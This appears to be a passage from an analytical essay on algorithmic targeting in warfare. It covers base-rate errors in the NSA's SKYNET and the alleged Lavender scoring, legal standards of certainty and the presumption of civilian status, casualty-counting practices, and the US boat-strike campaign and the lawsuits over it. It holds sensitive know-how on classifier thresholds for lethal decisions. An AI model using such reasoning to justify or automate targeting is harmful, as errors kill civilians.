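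| Share of militants in the group | Chance that a flagged person is a militant |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% |

Choosing the right row requires knowing the base rate, the share of the group who are militants. Nobody has a census of a secret organisation, so this rate is a guess, usually made by the people who put the group together. If they believe that one suspect in ten is a militant and the truth is one in a thousand, they will think the tool is almost never wrong, even though more than half of the people it flags are innocent.

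The 0.1% rate may not hold for the group either. The innocent people on a list of suspects are there because they resemble militants. They may be militants' brothers, landlords or customers. If the tool wrongly flags 5% of them instead of 0.1%, a third of the people it flags are innocent even when the guess of one in ten is right. If officers chose the group by its phone contacts and the tool also scores phone contacts, the officers are counting the same evidence twice, much as the Kabul analysts did with Ahmadi's passengers and his winding route.

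### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried out a classifier of this kind on phone records from Pakistan, to find couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. Edward Snowden leaked its slides on the project, which date from June 2012 and appear in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015). Starting with a handful of couriers' phones, analysts searched about 55 million phones for others that "behave similarly", using 80 features for each. They used only *metadata*, meaning records of where a phone was and whom it contacted, without the content of the calls. According to The Intercept (2015), a related presentation listed behaviours that interested the analysts, such as frequent changes of SIM card, taking incoming calls only, and overnight trips.

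To test the method, the analysts used seven known courier phones. They held out one at a time, trained the program on the rest, and checked whether it could find the held-out phone among 100,000 randomly chosen phones, which they assumed belonged to innocent people. Their first version looked for phones close to the couriers' average. When they set the cut-off so that it missed half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20% of the other phones. A random forest reduced that to 0.18%, and after the analysts added more training examples it fell to 0.008%.

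Even those low rates produce many false hits across 55 million phones. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated about 99,000 at the 0.18% rate. The improved version would still produce about 4,400. Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were. If they had 100 phones, the improved version would flag 50 of them and 4,400 other phones, so about 1% of the flagged phones would belong to couriers.

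The rates are also based on only seven couriers, so a program that finds half of them has found three or four. Finding four out of seven is compatible with a true success rate from about 18% to 90%, and the seven may well have shared a network and habits. The results also depended on the comparison group. According to the slides, the simpler method did much worse when the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had been seen in Pakistan and never left the region, which are presumably the phones it would have to sort in practice.

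Part of the improvement to 0.008% is circular if the mobile phones added as examples were also among the test cases, which is unclear from the slides. The analysts found these phones by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping only phones whose travel looked "interesting", and travel is one of the main things the classifier measures. Adding the phones also made the results slightly worse by another measure on the slides, how near the top of the ranking the couriers came.

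When the analysts ran the classifier on all 55 million phones, 21 of the 500 with the highest scores were already under surveillance. They would have expected fewer than one by chance, and concluded that they were on the right track. This shows that the program found the sort of phone that interested the NSA, but it's weaker evidence that the program found couriers, because the part of the list The Intercept could see included members of Pakistan's own spy agency and somebody described only as "Sikh Extremist".

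The highest-scoring phone that travelled between Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and received several of his taped messages. The slide about Zaidan lists his employer and labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied. The NSA declined to explain the label. The Committee to Protect Journalists (2015) objected to treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism.

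Zaidan's score largely reflected what the analysts had asked for. They wanted phones that moved like a courier's, and a reporter who meets militants and collects their tapes has a phone like that. The mistake was to infer "belongs to al-Qaeda" from "behaves like a courier". His case shows why innocent people in a suspicious group are so hard to identify: his job gave him the same travel pattern as the people the agency wanted to find.

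The slides don't show that anyone used scores from SKYNET to choose whom to kill, though some commentators have blamed the program for deaths in drone strikes. The slides present preliminary results, and a courier is usually more useful alive because he can lead the people tracking him to someone else, as one led the CIA to bin Laden. But metadata did inform strikes in general. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata".

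### Lavender

The allegations about Israel's Lavender system are much more direct. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that the army had used it to choose people to bomb in Gaza. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the officers' accounts, summarised their claims that Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, had listed up to 37,000 Palestinians, and was right about 90% of the time. In a copy of the original report in the AI Incident Database, one officer said he would spend about 20 seconds checking each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the target was a man.

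If one identification in ten was wrong, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. That is under 0.2% of Gaza's roughly two million other residents, so a developer could truthfully describe the same system as wrong about fewer than two civilians in a thousand. But the one-in-ten figure comes only from the officers' accounts, and *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that nobody has independently audited the internal assessment behind it. The figure also depends on what the army counted as an error. Fortune relays a claim that the training data for militants included civil defence workers, and an assessor who regarded such workers as militants would have counted flagging them as correct.

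Reviewing 37,000 people for twenty seconds each would take one officer about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour each, it would take around 18 years. One officer told +972 that he had "zero added value as a human". Checking that the target is male also removes few mistakes. Nearly all militants are men, but so are half of the people who aren't militants, so confirming that a target is male only about doubles the odds that he is a militant.

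The Israeli military, the IDF (2024), rejects this description in a statement last updated in October 2026. It calls Lavender a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. IDF rules don't allow an analyst to treat someone as a target just because he is in the database. The analyst must examine the case independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander then decides whether to strike. In an earlier reply to The Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

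The two accounts conflict on whether Lavender scores people at all. Both could be true about the human check, because the IDF describes the independent examination its rules require and the officers describe what they did in October 2023. The officers are anonymous, but there were six of them and some of what they said reflected badly on themselves. Their account of the hurried checks is probably the better guide to practice, at least in the units where they worked, though the numbers are less certain.

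Little evidence has emerged since then to settle the matter. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak say they think Lavender scores everyone in Gaza and that people above a threshold become targets. Rehak identifies the method as *positive-unlabelled learning*, in which a program learns from some known members of a category and many people whose category nobody has recorded. The two rely partly on journalists' investigations, so they don't provide an independent check on the officers' accounts. *Naza*, a documentary that won a jury prize at the Venice film festival in September 2026, adds accounts from soldiers who took part.

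Human Rights Watch raised a different worry in September 2024, after examining military publications. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* reports that the publications described linking people to armed groups through shared chat groups or repeated changes of phone and address. Human Rights Watch cautioned that it could not fully establish what data went into Lavender. Before the war, changing address several times in a month might have been a fairly good sign that somebody was hiding. Once bombing had driven much of Gaza from its homes, innocent people were moving constantly. A program that kept its prewar weights would still treat frequent moves as suspicious.

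### Where the ground truth comes from

Calculating any of the error rates so far requires someone to know who the militants are. A bank that uses a classifier to find stolen cards learns within weeks whether it was right, because customers complain. An army rarely gets such feedback. Its labels mostly come from earlier intelligence judgements, so any mistakes in those judgements become part of the standard it uses to test the machine.

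Zaidan was apparently already on a terrorism watch list when SKYNET scored him. An analyst who looked up the top result would have found "member of al-Qaeda" in his file and taken it as confirmation, but the presentation contains no evidence for that designation. The IDF's tools also depend on earlier human judgments. The IDF says, as reassurance, that they work on sources that analysts had already "gathered, assessed, and categorized". This is some reassurance that the tools don't invent information, but cross-referencing can't correct a wrong category if the sources all took it from the same analyst.

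Militants are also rare, so there are few good labels for training a model. Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google's parent company, told a conference in 2017 that machine learning needs millions of examples, which makes terrorism a much harder problem than traffic.

A strike destroys much of the evidence that could correct a label. The dead man can't explain what was in his bag, and his phone and papers may burn with him. *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu* (TRT Haber, 2026) relays another claim by +972, that when a strike killed someone the system had flagged, the army recorded that person as a terrorist. TRT is the Turkish state broadcaster and openly hostile to Israel, so the claim needs better confirmation. If it is true, the recorded error rate for those strikes would be zero no matter how many of the dead were civilians. Engineers who trained a new version on those records would teach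 it to repeat the old version's mistakes.

A label that was correct when entered can go out of date, as early reports suggested had happened with the school in Minab. Baker (2026), in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, puts the number killed in the strike at between 175 and 180, most of them girls aged seven to 12. Within days, commentators were asking whether Anthropic's chatbot Claude had picked the target. Baker argues that chatbots had nothing to do with the targeting and that the cause was a series of human choices over many years. XUNICEF News and Views (2026), a blog that summarises his article, mentions failures of judgement that kept the school on a target list for a decade. A faster system makes this kind of error more dangerous because it can turn an old entry into a strike before anyone has a reason to check the building again.

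Baker's article also covers Maven, the best-known American system for machine-assisted targeting, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to label objects in drone video automatically. The IDF confirms that its analysts use Lavender and Habsora ("the Gospel"), which suggests buildings and other objects for them to investigate. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that target production rose from 50 a year to 100 a day when it used such a system in 2021. Neither country appears to have published a tested error rate for any of these tools, so as of late 2026 outsiders can say that both militaries use them and that they are fast, but not how often they are right.

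### Two meanings of accuracy

Armed forces do have good figures for a different kind of accuracy, how close a missile lands to its aim point. Suchman, who studies how people work with technology, argues in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* that officials confuse hitting the designated target with having chosen a legitimate one. The missile that killed Ahmadi hit the car the crew had chosen. Better guidance can't fix a mistake in that choice, and Suchman thinks talk of precision helps to hide such mistakes.

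She quotes Obama's adviser Brennan, who in 2012 suggested that no weapon had ever distinguished better between an al-Qaeda terrorist and innocent civilians. She compares this claim with figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism on drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015. Of 3,341 people killed, the bureau identified 52 (1.6%) as high-profile targets, 534 as civilians and another 190 as children. It could only list the remaining 2,565 (77%) as "other". Nobody, therefore, could have supported Brennan's claim with public evidence, though the figures don't show that most of the dead were innocent, since many of the "others" may have been fighters.

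Suchman expects the same confusion from Maven. Its developers started with 38 categories of object and 150,000 hand-labelled images. A program can learn to recognise a pickup truck from such images, but Suchman asks what the profile of an "ISIS pickup truck" would be, since that label goes beyond the picture, as "car bomb" did in Mosul. She concludes that no technological solution exists and that automation can only make matters worse. Her distinction between what a picture shows and what a label adds holds, but her conclusion goes further than her argument supports. A program could warn a crew that the building below was on a list of aid offices without having to recognise an enemy, and such a warning might have saved ten people in Kabul.

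Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long hoped for the opposite outcome. He argues that soldiers behave badly because they shoot out of fear or revenge, and under stress they ignore information that doesn't fit what they expect. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until it was sure, even if it was destroyed as a result. It could also combine more sources of information than a person can in the time available. Arkin claims only that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than people do, not that they would be perfect. He and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor", a component that checks each proposed attack against coded rules and blocks the ones that break them.

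The comparison with real soldiers is fair, and the Kabul and Uruzgan strikes both support what Arkin says about human judgement. His argument works best where the facts are visible and the danger is panic, as when a car approaches a checkpoint too fast. It works less well for people like Zaidan, because a governor applies its rules to the facts it receives. If a classifier has already labelled a journalist as a militant, the governor will correctly apply the rule for militants. Even though the machine doesn't panic, frightened or biased people may have labelled its training examples.

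### When a belief is good enough to act on

Arkin and Suchman disagree about whether a machine could ever know enough to pick a target. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, asks what "knowing enough" would mean for a machine, or for a machine and a person working together. She begins with the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose a soldier believes a man is a civilian because the aid group Médecins Sans Frontières is treating him. If the man is a civilian, the soldier is right, but only by luck, since the group treats fighters too. Devitt wants a targeting system whose correct answers don't depend on luck.

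A justified belief can still be true by luck. In another of her examples, a soldier in a tank holds fire because a normally reliable data feed shows civilians in front of a building. An enemy has faked the feed, but by coincidence real civilians are walking past. The soldier's belief is true and justified, but he doesn't know the civilians are there, because the feed would have shown the same thing if the street had been empty. The same test for a classifier's label is whether it would have been different if the person had been innocent. Zaidan's label very likely would have been the same, because his work gave him a courier's travel pattern.

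Devitt combines two theories to deal with this. In *Bayesian epistemology*, an agent holds beliefs to varying degrees, revises them as evidence arrives, and acts on its best estimate. In *virtue epistemology*, which she takes from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, a belief counts as knowledge when it is true because of the believer's competence, just as a good archer hits the target through skill rather than a lucky gust. Sosa calls this *animal knowledge* when the believer just gets things right, and *reflective knowledge* when the believer also understands how the belief came about and why it is reliable.

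Devitt proposes that the standard depend on the risk. A drone may navigate and sort its video using degrees of belief, because it can correct a wrong turn. For lethal targeting, the system should switch to reflective knowledge, with "appropriate human input and control". A drone that normally checks a target using its own cameras, a human operator and outside intelligence might therefore have to withdraw if it lost communications, even if its cameras still identified the target with high confidence. Devitt also expects people to demand far greater competence from a machine than from a soldier, partly because an error in one program can recur in hundreds or thousands of copies.

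This would rule out the 20-second check. An officer who confirms only that a flagged person is male doesn't know why the program flagged him or how often it is wrong about people like him, so the officer and the program together have, at best, animal knowledge. Devitt leaves open how competent a system must be before anyone uses it in combat. She also relies on the idea of a process that people have shown to be reliable, and reliability is easier to show for some weapons than for others. Her example of a narrow, dependable system is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that automatically shoots at incoming missiles, using criteria such as whether an object is approaching and how fast. Engineers can fire test missiles at a Phalanx and count how many it stops. They can't run the same test on a program that looks for militants, because they would need a large group of people whose true allegiance they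 already knew.

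## Who counts as an enemy, and who must prove it

Checking a program against people's true allegiance treats being an enemy as a fact about a person, which it often is. A man who builds bombs for the Islamic State is fighting for it whatever anyone in Washington thinks. But an enemy is also someone a government has decided to fight, and a drone crew can't learn what the government has decided by watching the man through a camera.

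### Decided or discovered

The German jurist Carl Schmitt made the best-known case that the decision comes first. In *The Concept of the Political* (1932), he argued that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy, much as morality rests on good and evil. He meant a public enemy, not a personal one: a group that another group is prepared to fight. The enemy need not be wicked, and doing business with it may even be profitable. It is the enemy because a people sees it as a threat to their way of life, serious enough that war is a real possibility. Schmitt argued that only the people involved could judge whether the threat was that serious, and that no general rule or neutral third party could settle it for them. In a state, the political authority made that judgement.

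Schmitt joined the Nazi party a year later, and his theory suits any government that doesn't want a court to review its choice of victims. Neither point shows that he was wrong. Part of the theory is plainly right as a description, since governments do decide whom to fight. But if that decision is all that makes someone an enemy, a government could choose its enemies unwisely but never be mistaken about who they were, and the US military was mistaken about Zemari Ahmadi. Schmitt could answer that he was writing about groups. On that reading, the US government decided that ISIS-K was an enemy, but whether Ahmadi belonged to ISIS-K was a question of fact.

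Lawyers accept that answer for individuals but dispute what Schmitt says about groups. Under the law of war, a government can't create an armed conflict with a private group just by announcing one. Since a 1995 ruling by the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the usual test has been whether an organised armed group is involved in protracted armed violence. Within such a conflict, a person's status depends on membership and conduct. Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a member of an armed group may be attacked if his continuing role is to fight. Any other civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities, for example by planting a mine. The United States uses a broader definition of membership that can include people whose job isn't fighting, but it also claims to apply a test rather than simply choose who counts as an enemy.

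Suppose somebody recovers a boat full of cocaine, and its crew admit that a cartel was paying them. Two governments could agree on what the boat was carrying and still disagree on whether the crew were enemies, with one calling them combatants and the other calling them criminals. In Kabul, everyone agreed that an aid worker delivering water was not a lawful target, so evidence about what was in the jugs could end the argument.

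Facts can still matter in a dispute over the category if both sides accept the same test. Sustained gun battles between a cartel and American forces would be evidence of an armed conflict. But if one side thinks that selling deadly drugs is itself an armed attack and the other doesn't, better surveillance won't resolve their disagreement. They need a legal argument and someone with the authority to decide it.

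### How much doubt is too much

Even when the category isn't in dispute, someone has to prove that a person falls into it. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, puts that burden on the attacker, who must consider the person a civilian in case of doubt.

The article doesn't specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. If any doubt were enough, hardly any attack could go ahead. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption applied only where substantial doubt remained after a commander had assessed the available information. In its 2003 judgment of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether someone in the attacker's position, with the same information, could reasonably have believed that the target was a combatant. The United States never ratified the protocol, and in its 2015 Law of War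 Manual the Pentagon denied that other states' practice had made the presumption binding on everyone. It changed its position in July 2023 and instructed commanders to presume that people are protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise.

American rules of engagement for Iraq in 2003 defined *positive identification* as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". The name is misleading, because a soldier can meet this standard without knowing who the person is, as long as he is reasonably certain that the person is a legitimate military target.

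"Near certainty" is supposed to be a stricter standard than "reasonable certainty". In May 2013, the Obama administration published a policy for strikes outside areas of active hostilities. It required near certainty both that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. A crew may be justified in one of these judgements and wrong about the other. Neither phrase is defined as a probability, so an officer who takes "reasonable certainty" to mean 70% and one who takes it to mean 95% can both follow the rule, approve very different strikes and never notice that they disagree.

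### A threshold from the costs of error

One way to get a number is to compare how bad the two mistakes are. Let *p* be the probability that the target is hostile. Let *W* be the harm from a wrongful strike, which hits a harmless target, and *R* the harm from wrongful restraint, which spares a hostile one. Count the harm from a correct decision as zero.

If the crew strikes, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*. If it holds fire, it is wrong with probability *p*, and the expected cost is *p* × *R*. Striking is the better choice only if

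(1 − *p*) × *W* < *p* × *R*

Adding *p* × *W* to both sides gives *W* < *p* × (*W* + *R*), and therefore

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *R*)

The crew should strike only if the probability of hostility exceeds the harm of a wrongful strike divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of wrongful restraint. If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as wrongful restraint, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%.

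| A wrongful strike is | Strike only above |
|---|---|
| as bad as wrongful restraint | 50% |
| 3 times as bad | 75% |
| 9 times as bad | 90% |
| 19 times as bad | 95% |
| 99 times as bad | 99% |

The table can also be read in reverse. A flagged person in the city of one million has an 8% chance of being a militant. An officer who would kill a man on that chance is treating wrongful restraint as more than 11 times as bad as killing an innocent man, though he might not say so if asked.

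The weak point is the estimate of *R*, because the threshold depends heavily on it and the commander has to guess it while afraid of an attack that hasn't happened. The bomb at Kabul airport killed about 183 people, and the strike on Ahmadi's car killed ten. If a commander expects a second bomber to kill as many as the first and counts only deaths, his threshold is 10 / (10 + 183), or about 5%. He could order the strike while believing that the car was almost certainly harmless. If guards at the airport would stop nine bombers out of ten, the expected deaths from not striking fall to about 18 and the threshold rises to 35%.

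This is a good reason to have a legal standard that doesn't fall whenever the stakes rise. Another objection to the formula is moral, that a state may not kill an innocent person merely because the calculation favours it. The formula also gives the required probability only once everyone agrees on what "hostile" means. For example, a 99% probability that a man is a smuggler doesn't justify attacking him if smugglers aren't lawful targets.

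### Men whom nobody identified

After a strike, somebody has to classify the dead. Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will*, a May 2012 *New York Times* article, that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Their sources were several administration officials, most of them unnamed. Officials defended the method as simple logic, arguing that people found with a senior al-Qaeda member are probably up to no good.

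If the report is right, the method reversed the presumption in Article 50. It put the burden of proof on the dead, who couldn't meet it, and on their relatives, who lived in places American investigators hardly ever visited.

The White House denied this a year later in the 2013 policy document, stating that males of military age may be non-combatants and that officials did not deem all of them near a target to be combatants. The denial rules out a universal rule, but it leaves open how officials classified a man when they knew only his sex, his approximate age and where he died. Becker and Shane had described the effect of the counting method in practice, so both their report and the denial could be close to the truth.

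The officials' logic is flawed even if they were right about most of the men. Suppose a strike kills ten unidentified men, each of whom had a 70% chance of being a fighter. The best estimate is that three of the ten were civilians. But an official who classifies each man separately, as whatever he was more likely to be, will record no civilian deaths. After a hundred such strikes, the official count of civilian deaths will be about 300 too low, although each judgement looked reasonable.

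In *Military-Age Males in Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare* (2021), the political scientist Sarah Shoker argues that American forces used the category "military-age male", which doesn't mean "combatant", to single out men and boys for different treatment. Eventually, she argues, officials counting the dead could use being male as shorthand for being a combatant. Age is also hard to judge from the air, as the conflicting reports from Uruzgan showed, and observers can easily count an adolescent boy as military-age. The rules for approving strikes later treated civilian men differently from women and children too. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that the first Trump administration's rules for some countries kept "near certainty" for the safety of women and children, but required only "reasonable certainty" that civilian men would not be harmed.

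The Drone Papers, secret documents that The Intercept published in October 2015, give some evidence of how the US military labelled the people it killed. They cover Operation Haymaker, a special operations campaign in northeastern Afghanistan. Between January 2012 and February 2013, its airstrikes killed more than 200 people, and 35 of them were the intended targets. The military recorded the others as "enemies killed in action" and, according to the leaker, kept that label unless evidence emerged that a dead man had not been a fighter.

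Many of the other 165 or so may well have been fighters, since a wanted commander often travels with armed men. The documents also concern a war zone, where the 2013 policy didn't apply, so they don't prove that the White House was lying. But they suggest that at least one command labeled unidentified men "enemy" by default.

### The boat strikes

The Caribbean campaign makes these problems harder because the US government and its critics disagree about who counts as an enemy as well as about the facts. On September 2, 2025, the US military used an aircraft painted like a civilian plane to attack a boat from Venezuela that it accused of smuggling drugs. It has since struck boats across the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific in an operation called Southern Spear. Drones launched from naval ships have carried out most of the strikes, according to a White House official. The strike of November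 30, 2026 killed six people and was the 73rd that the military has disclosed. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) gives the Associated Press's count of at least 246 dead in the campaign and UPI's of at least 249.

The military announces most strikes in nearly the same words. In a November post, for example, it said that the boat was on a known smuggling route and that "confirmed intelligence revealed the vessel's active involvement in narco-trafficking". It called the six dead "narco-terrorists" but gave no names, nationalities or exact location. The military had not published evidence that any of the boats carried drugs when CBS News' *1 killed, 2 survive U.S. strike on boat in eastern Pacific* covered a strike in May. A spokesperson for US Southern Command, which oversees the campaign, had told the network that it could not discuss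 "specific sources or methods".

Secrecy has a real purpose, since publishing an intercept can get an informant killed. But it leaves outsiders with only the route to judge by, which is weak evidence. Las Cuevas, a fishing village in Trinidad, is about 20 nautical miles from Venezuela, and many of its residents cross over to fish or work on farms, presumably using some of the same water as the smugglers.

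The military has occasionally offered more evidence. The Maritime Executive's *Search Launched for Four Survivors After U.S. Strike on Three Drug Boats* (2025) reports that when the military attacked three boats on December 30, 2025, it claimed that they had been travelling in formation and had transferred suspected narcotics between them. If the crew saw the transfer clearly, this is much better evidence than the route. But the military described the cargo only as suspected narcotics, and whether it was narcotics matters most.

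Democracy Now!'s *Alejandro Was Murdered* (2025) reports that after a strike on September 15, 2025, President Trump cited as proof big bags of cocaine and fentanyl spattered all over the ocean, and said there was recorded evidence of the boat leaving. The family of Alejandro Carranza Medina, a Colombian, say he died in that strike while fishing for marlin and tuna. Bags in the water would make an ordinary fishing trip less likely, but a video of them can't show what they contain. Somebody would have to collect one and test it, and the missile destroys or scatters most of the cargo.

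### The government's case

The administration makes a factual argument and a legal one. The factual argument is that its intelligence is good. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on June 2, 2026 that the targeting criteria never rely on a single source and involve multiple checks. The Cipher Brief's *Rubio Lays Out Trump Administration's Iran Endgame* also quotes him as saying that the military had decided against some strikes because the boat didn't meet the criteria or there was doubt. If so, somebody is applying a threshold, though the public doesn't know what it is.

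The legal claim is that the United States is in an armed conflict with the drug cartels, and that the people on the boats are "unlawful combatants". A classified Justice Department opinion supports this. CNN's *Rubio defiende selección de objetivos en ataques de EE.UU. contra embarcaciones* (2026) reports that the opinion equates cartels with terrorists and focuses on the deaths that drugs cause in the United States. Many people are persuaded by the underlying argument that drugs kill far more Americans than al-Qaeda ever did, that the traffickers know it, and that decades of arrests haven't stopped them. Rubio said in September 2025 that seizing boats hadn't worked, because the cartels expect to lose some cargo and plan for it.

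Trump has gone further and claimed that each destroyed boat saves 25,000 American lives. Under the threshold formula, that number would justify striking a boat with four people aboard on a one-in-6,000 chance that it was carrying drugs. But the number can't be right. The military carried out at least 35 strikes between September and December 2025, which would have saved at least 875,000 people. The Center Square's *U.S. seeks dismissal of lawsuit over deadly boat strikes* puts the country's provisional overdose deaths that year at about 70,000, down nearly 14%. That is a fall of about 11,000, including any decline that had nothing to do with the boats. Fentanyl, which causes many of these deaths, mostly comes overland from Mexico, as critics note in CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people*.

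### What Congress heard

Members of Congress have seen more than the public has. At the June hearing, Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, said he couldn't reveal the three classified criteria for choosing a boat, but thought he could say that evidence of narcotics aboard was not one of them. Rand Paul, a Republican who also opposes the strikes, added that weapons weren't either. Rubio declined to discuss the specifics, and didn't contradict either senator in the published exchange.

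The military may still consider signs of drugs, but it apparently doesn't require them, so a boat could meet all three criteria and be carrying nothing illegal. The most likely explanation is that the criteria concern a link between the boat and an organisation that the government has designated as terrorist.

The Pentagon does not seem to require anyone to identify the people aboard a boat before striking it. After a closed briefing in October 2025, Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, told reporters that Pentagon officials had said they did not need to positively identify individuals on a boat, only to show a connection to a designated organisation. Blackburn (2026), in *'They are murder victims'*, notes earlier CNN reporting that military officials don't always know who everyone aboard is. Officials also told the Pentagon's inspector general that they couldn't publicly disclose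 how they decide whether to destroy a boat or have the Coast Guard intercept it.

The White House's standard reply is that every strike has been against "designated narcoterrorists". But a government can designate an organisation without knowing its members' names, and the designation doesn't show who is in a particular boat. The government applies the label to the boat and then to everyone aboard, as happened with the men who got into al-Harithi's car in Yemen.

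Kaine has read the files on roughly the first 46 strikes. In April he told colleagues there was "a profound mismatch" between what was happening and what the legal opinion assumed, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon's internal watchdog to probe US attacks on boats in the Caribbean*. By August he had concluded that the campaign had killed people who weren't involved in drug trafficking, and he wrote to Trump that they were "murder victims". He is a political opponent of the administration, and nobody without a clearance can check his reading. But his objection matters because he thinks the strikes fail the government's own test, even if one accepts the idea of a war with the cartels.

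The treatment of survivors is also hard to reconcile with the official account. Task & Purpose's *US carries out first strike on alleged drug boat in 2026* (2026) reports that the Navy picked up two men who had survived a strike in October 2025, and that the government sent them to their home countries and released them. The government could have held them until the fighting ended if they were enemy fighters in a war, or charged them if they were criminal suspects. Jacobs said the briefers had explained that the government couldn't meet the burden of proof for holding or trying survivors. If that's accurate, officials were willing to kill these men on evidence they thought was too weak to justify detaining them.

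Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate US military's boat strikes in Latin America* (2026) reports that two men survived the first explosion on September 2 and were clinging to the wreckage when a second strike killed them. The White House called the second strike self-defence, meant to ensure the boat was destroyed, and the strikes' defenders have said that the men may still have been in the fight. The law of war protects shipwrecked people who are no longer fighting, even if they were undoubtedly enemies an hour before. So the second strike is difficult to defend even for somebody who accepts the rest of the government's case.

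### Checks after the fact

In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general began evaluating whether the military had followed the Joint Targeting Cycle in the campaign. Military Times' *Pentagon watchdog evaluating US military's strikes on alleged drug boats* (2026) lists the cycle's six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of capabilities, the commander's decision, planning and execution, and assessment. The office gave no completion date. The evaluation might show whether analysts developed each target properly and whether anybody assessed the result. But it won't examine whether the strikes are legal, and the military could follow all six phases correctly while killing people it has no right to kill.

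The Pentagon's count doesn't help much. Turse (2026) reported in *Total Whitewash* in August that the department's latest casualty report listed no civilian deaths from the boat strikes. Government officials who spoke to him called the report "sickening" and a "joke". Investigators may have looked into every death and found a trafficker each time, or the department may count anyone on a targeted boat as a combatant, which would automatically make the total zero. The second explanation is more plausible when officials don't always know who was aboard. Counting everyone aboard as a combatant would be the method Becker and Shane described, but no longer limited to men.

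### The families from Trinidad

Two groups have taken the matter to American courts. In the earlier case, the mother of Chad Joseph, 26, and the sister of Rishi Samaroo, 41, sued in federal court in Massachusetts in January 2026. A strike on October 14, 2025 had killed both men and four others as they travelled from Venezuela to Trinidad. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the families' lawyers filed in June, gives their account.

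Joseph and Samaroo came from Las Cuevas and had been working on the same farm in Venezuela. Samaroo had sent his family videos of the cows and goats he looked after. Joseph had been trying for weeks to find a boat home, and after the first strike, in September, he rang his wife to tell her he hadn't been on that boat. On October 12 both men called to say they had found a ride. Two days later Trump announced the strike with a 33-second video of a small boat sitting still before a missile hits it. The men's phones are dead, and neither family has heard from them since.

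Trinidad's government says it has no information linking either man to illegal activities. The complaint discloses that Samaroo had spent 15 years in prison for his part in a homicide. That might make some people readier to believe the worst of him, but it isn't evidence of ties to a cartel. The complaint doesn't identify the other four people or account for everything the boat was carrying. It doesn't need to, because two farm workers who had hitched a ride would not be traffickers even if somebody had hidden drugs aboard.

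The families also argue that there is no armed conflict, because no cartel has fought sustained battles with American forces and trafficking isn't armed violence. In peacetime, the government may kill only as a last resort against a concrete and imminent threat to life. They add that the strike would be illegal even in a war, since neither man belonged to an armed group or was taking part in hostilities. On this view, evidence that the boat had carried cocaine would not make the strike lawful.

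The Justice Department hasn't answered either argument. In June it moved to dismiss the case, arguing that the families had sued in the wrong court, had relied on the wrong statute, and had not been formally appointed to represent the dead men's estates. To get those appointments, they first need a court in Trinidad to declare the men dead. Just Security's *Can the U.S. Government Be Sued for Wrongful Death* discusses two further obstacles. The United States has *sovereign immunity*, which means nobody can sue it without its consent, and judges may decline a case under the *political question doctrine* if they think the matter belongs to the president or Congress. This doctrine comes close to Schmitt's position. A judge who applied it would rule only that courts shouldn't decide whether the men were enemies.

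### The fishermen from Ecuador

The plaintiffs in the second case, *Flores Franco v. United States*, are sixteen Ecuadorian fishermen who survived the attack on their boat. They sued in Pittsburgh on November 16, 2026. They say two armed drones hit the boat, *La Negra Francisca Duarte II*, on March 17, hundreds of miles out in the Pacific. The attack set the boat on fire and badly burned two of the fishermen. By their account, armed men with American flags on their uniforms then tied their hands, hooded them and held them for about a day before handing them to a Salvadoran ship. They were home by the end of March.

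The most important part of the complaint is that Ecuadorian officials had boarded the boat a few hours before the alleged attack, searched it for three hours and cleared the crew, as WLRN's *Fishermen from Ecuador sue Trump administration over boat strike* (2026) reports. The officials found one irregularity, a mismatch between the crew and the departure list, which the captain acknowledged. If the United States attacked the boat, it did so just after a friendly government had inspected it in person.

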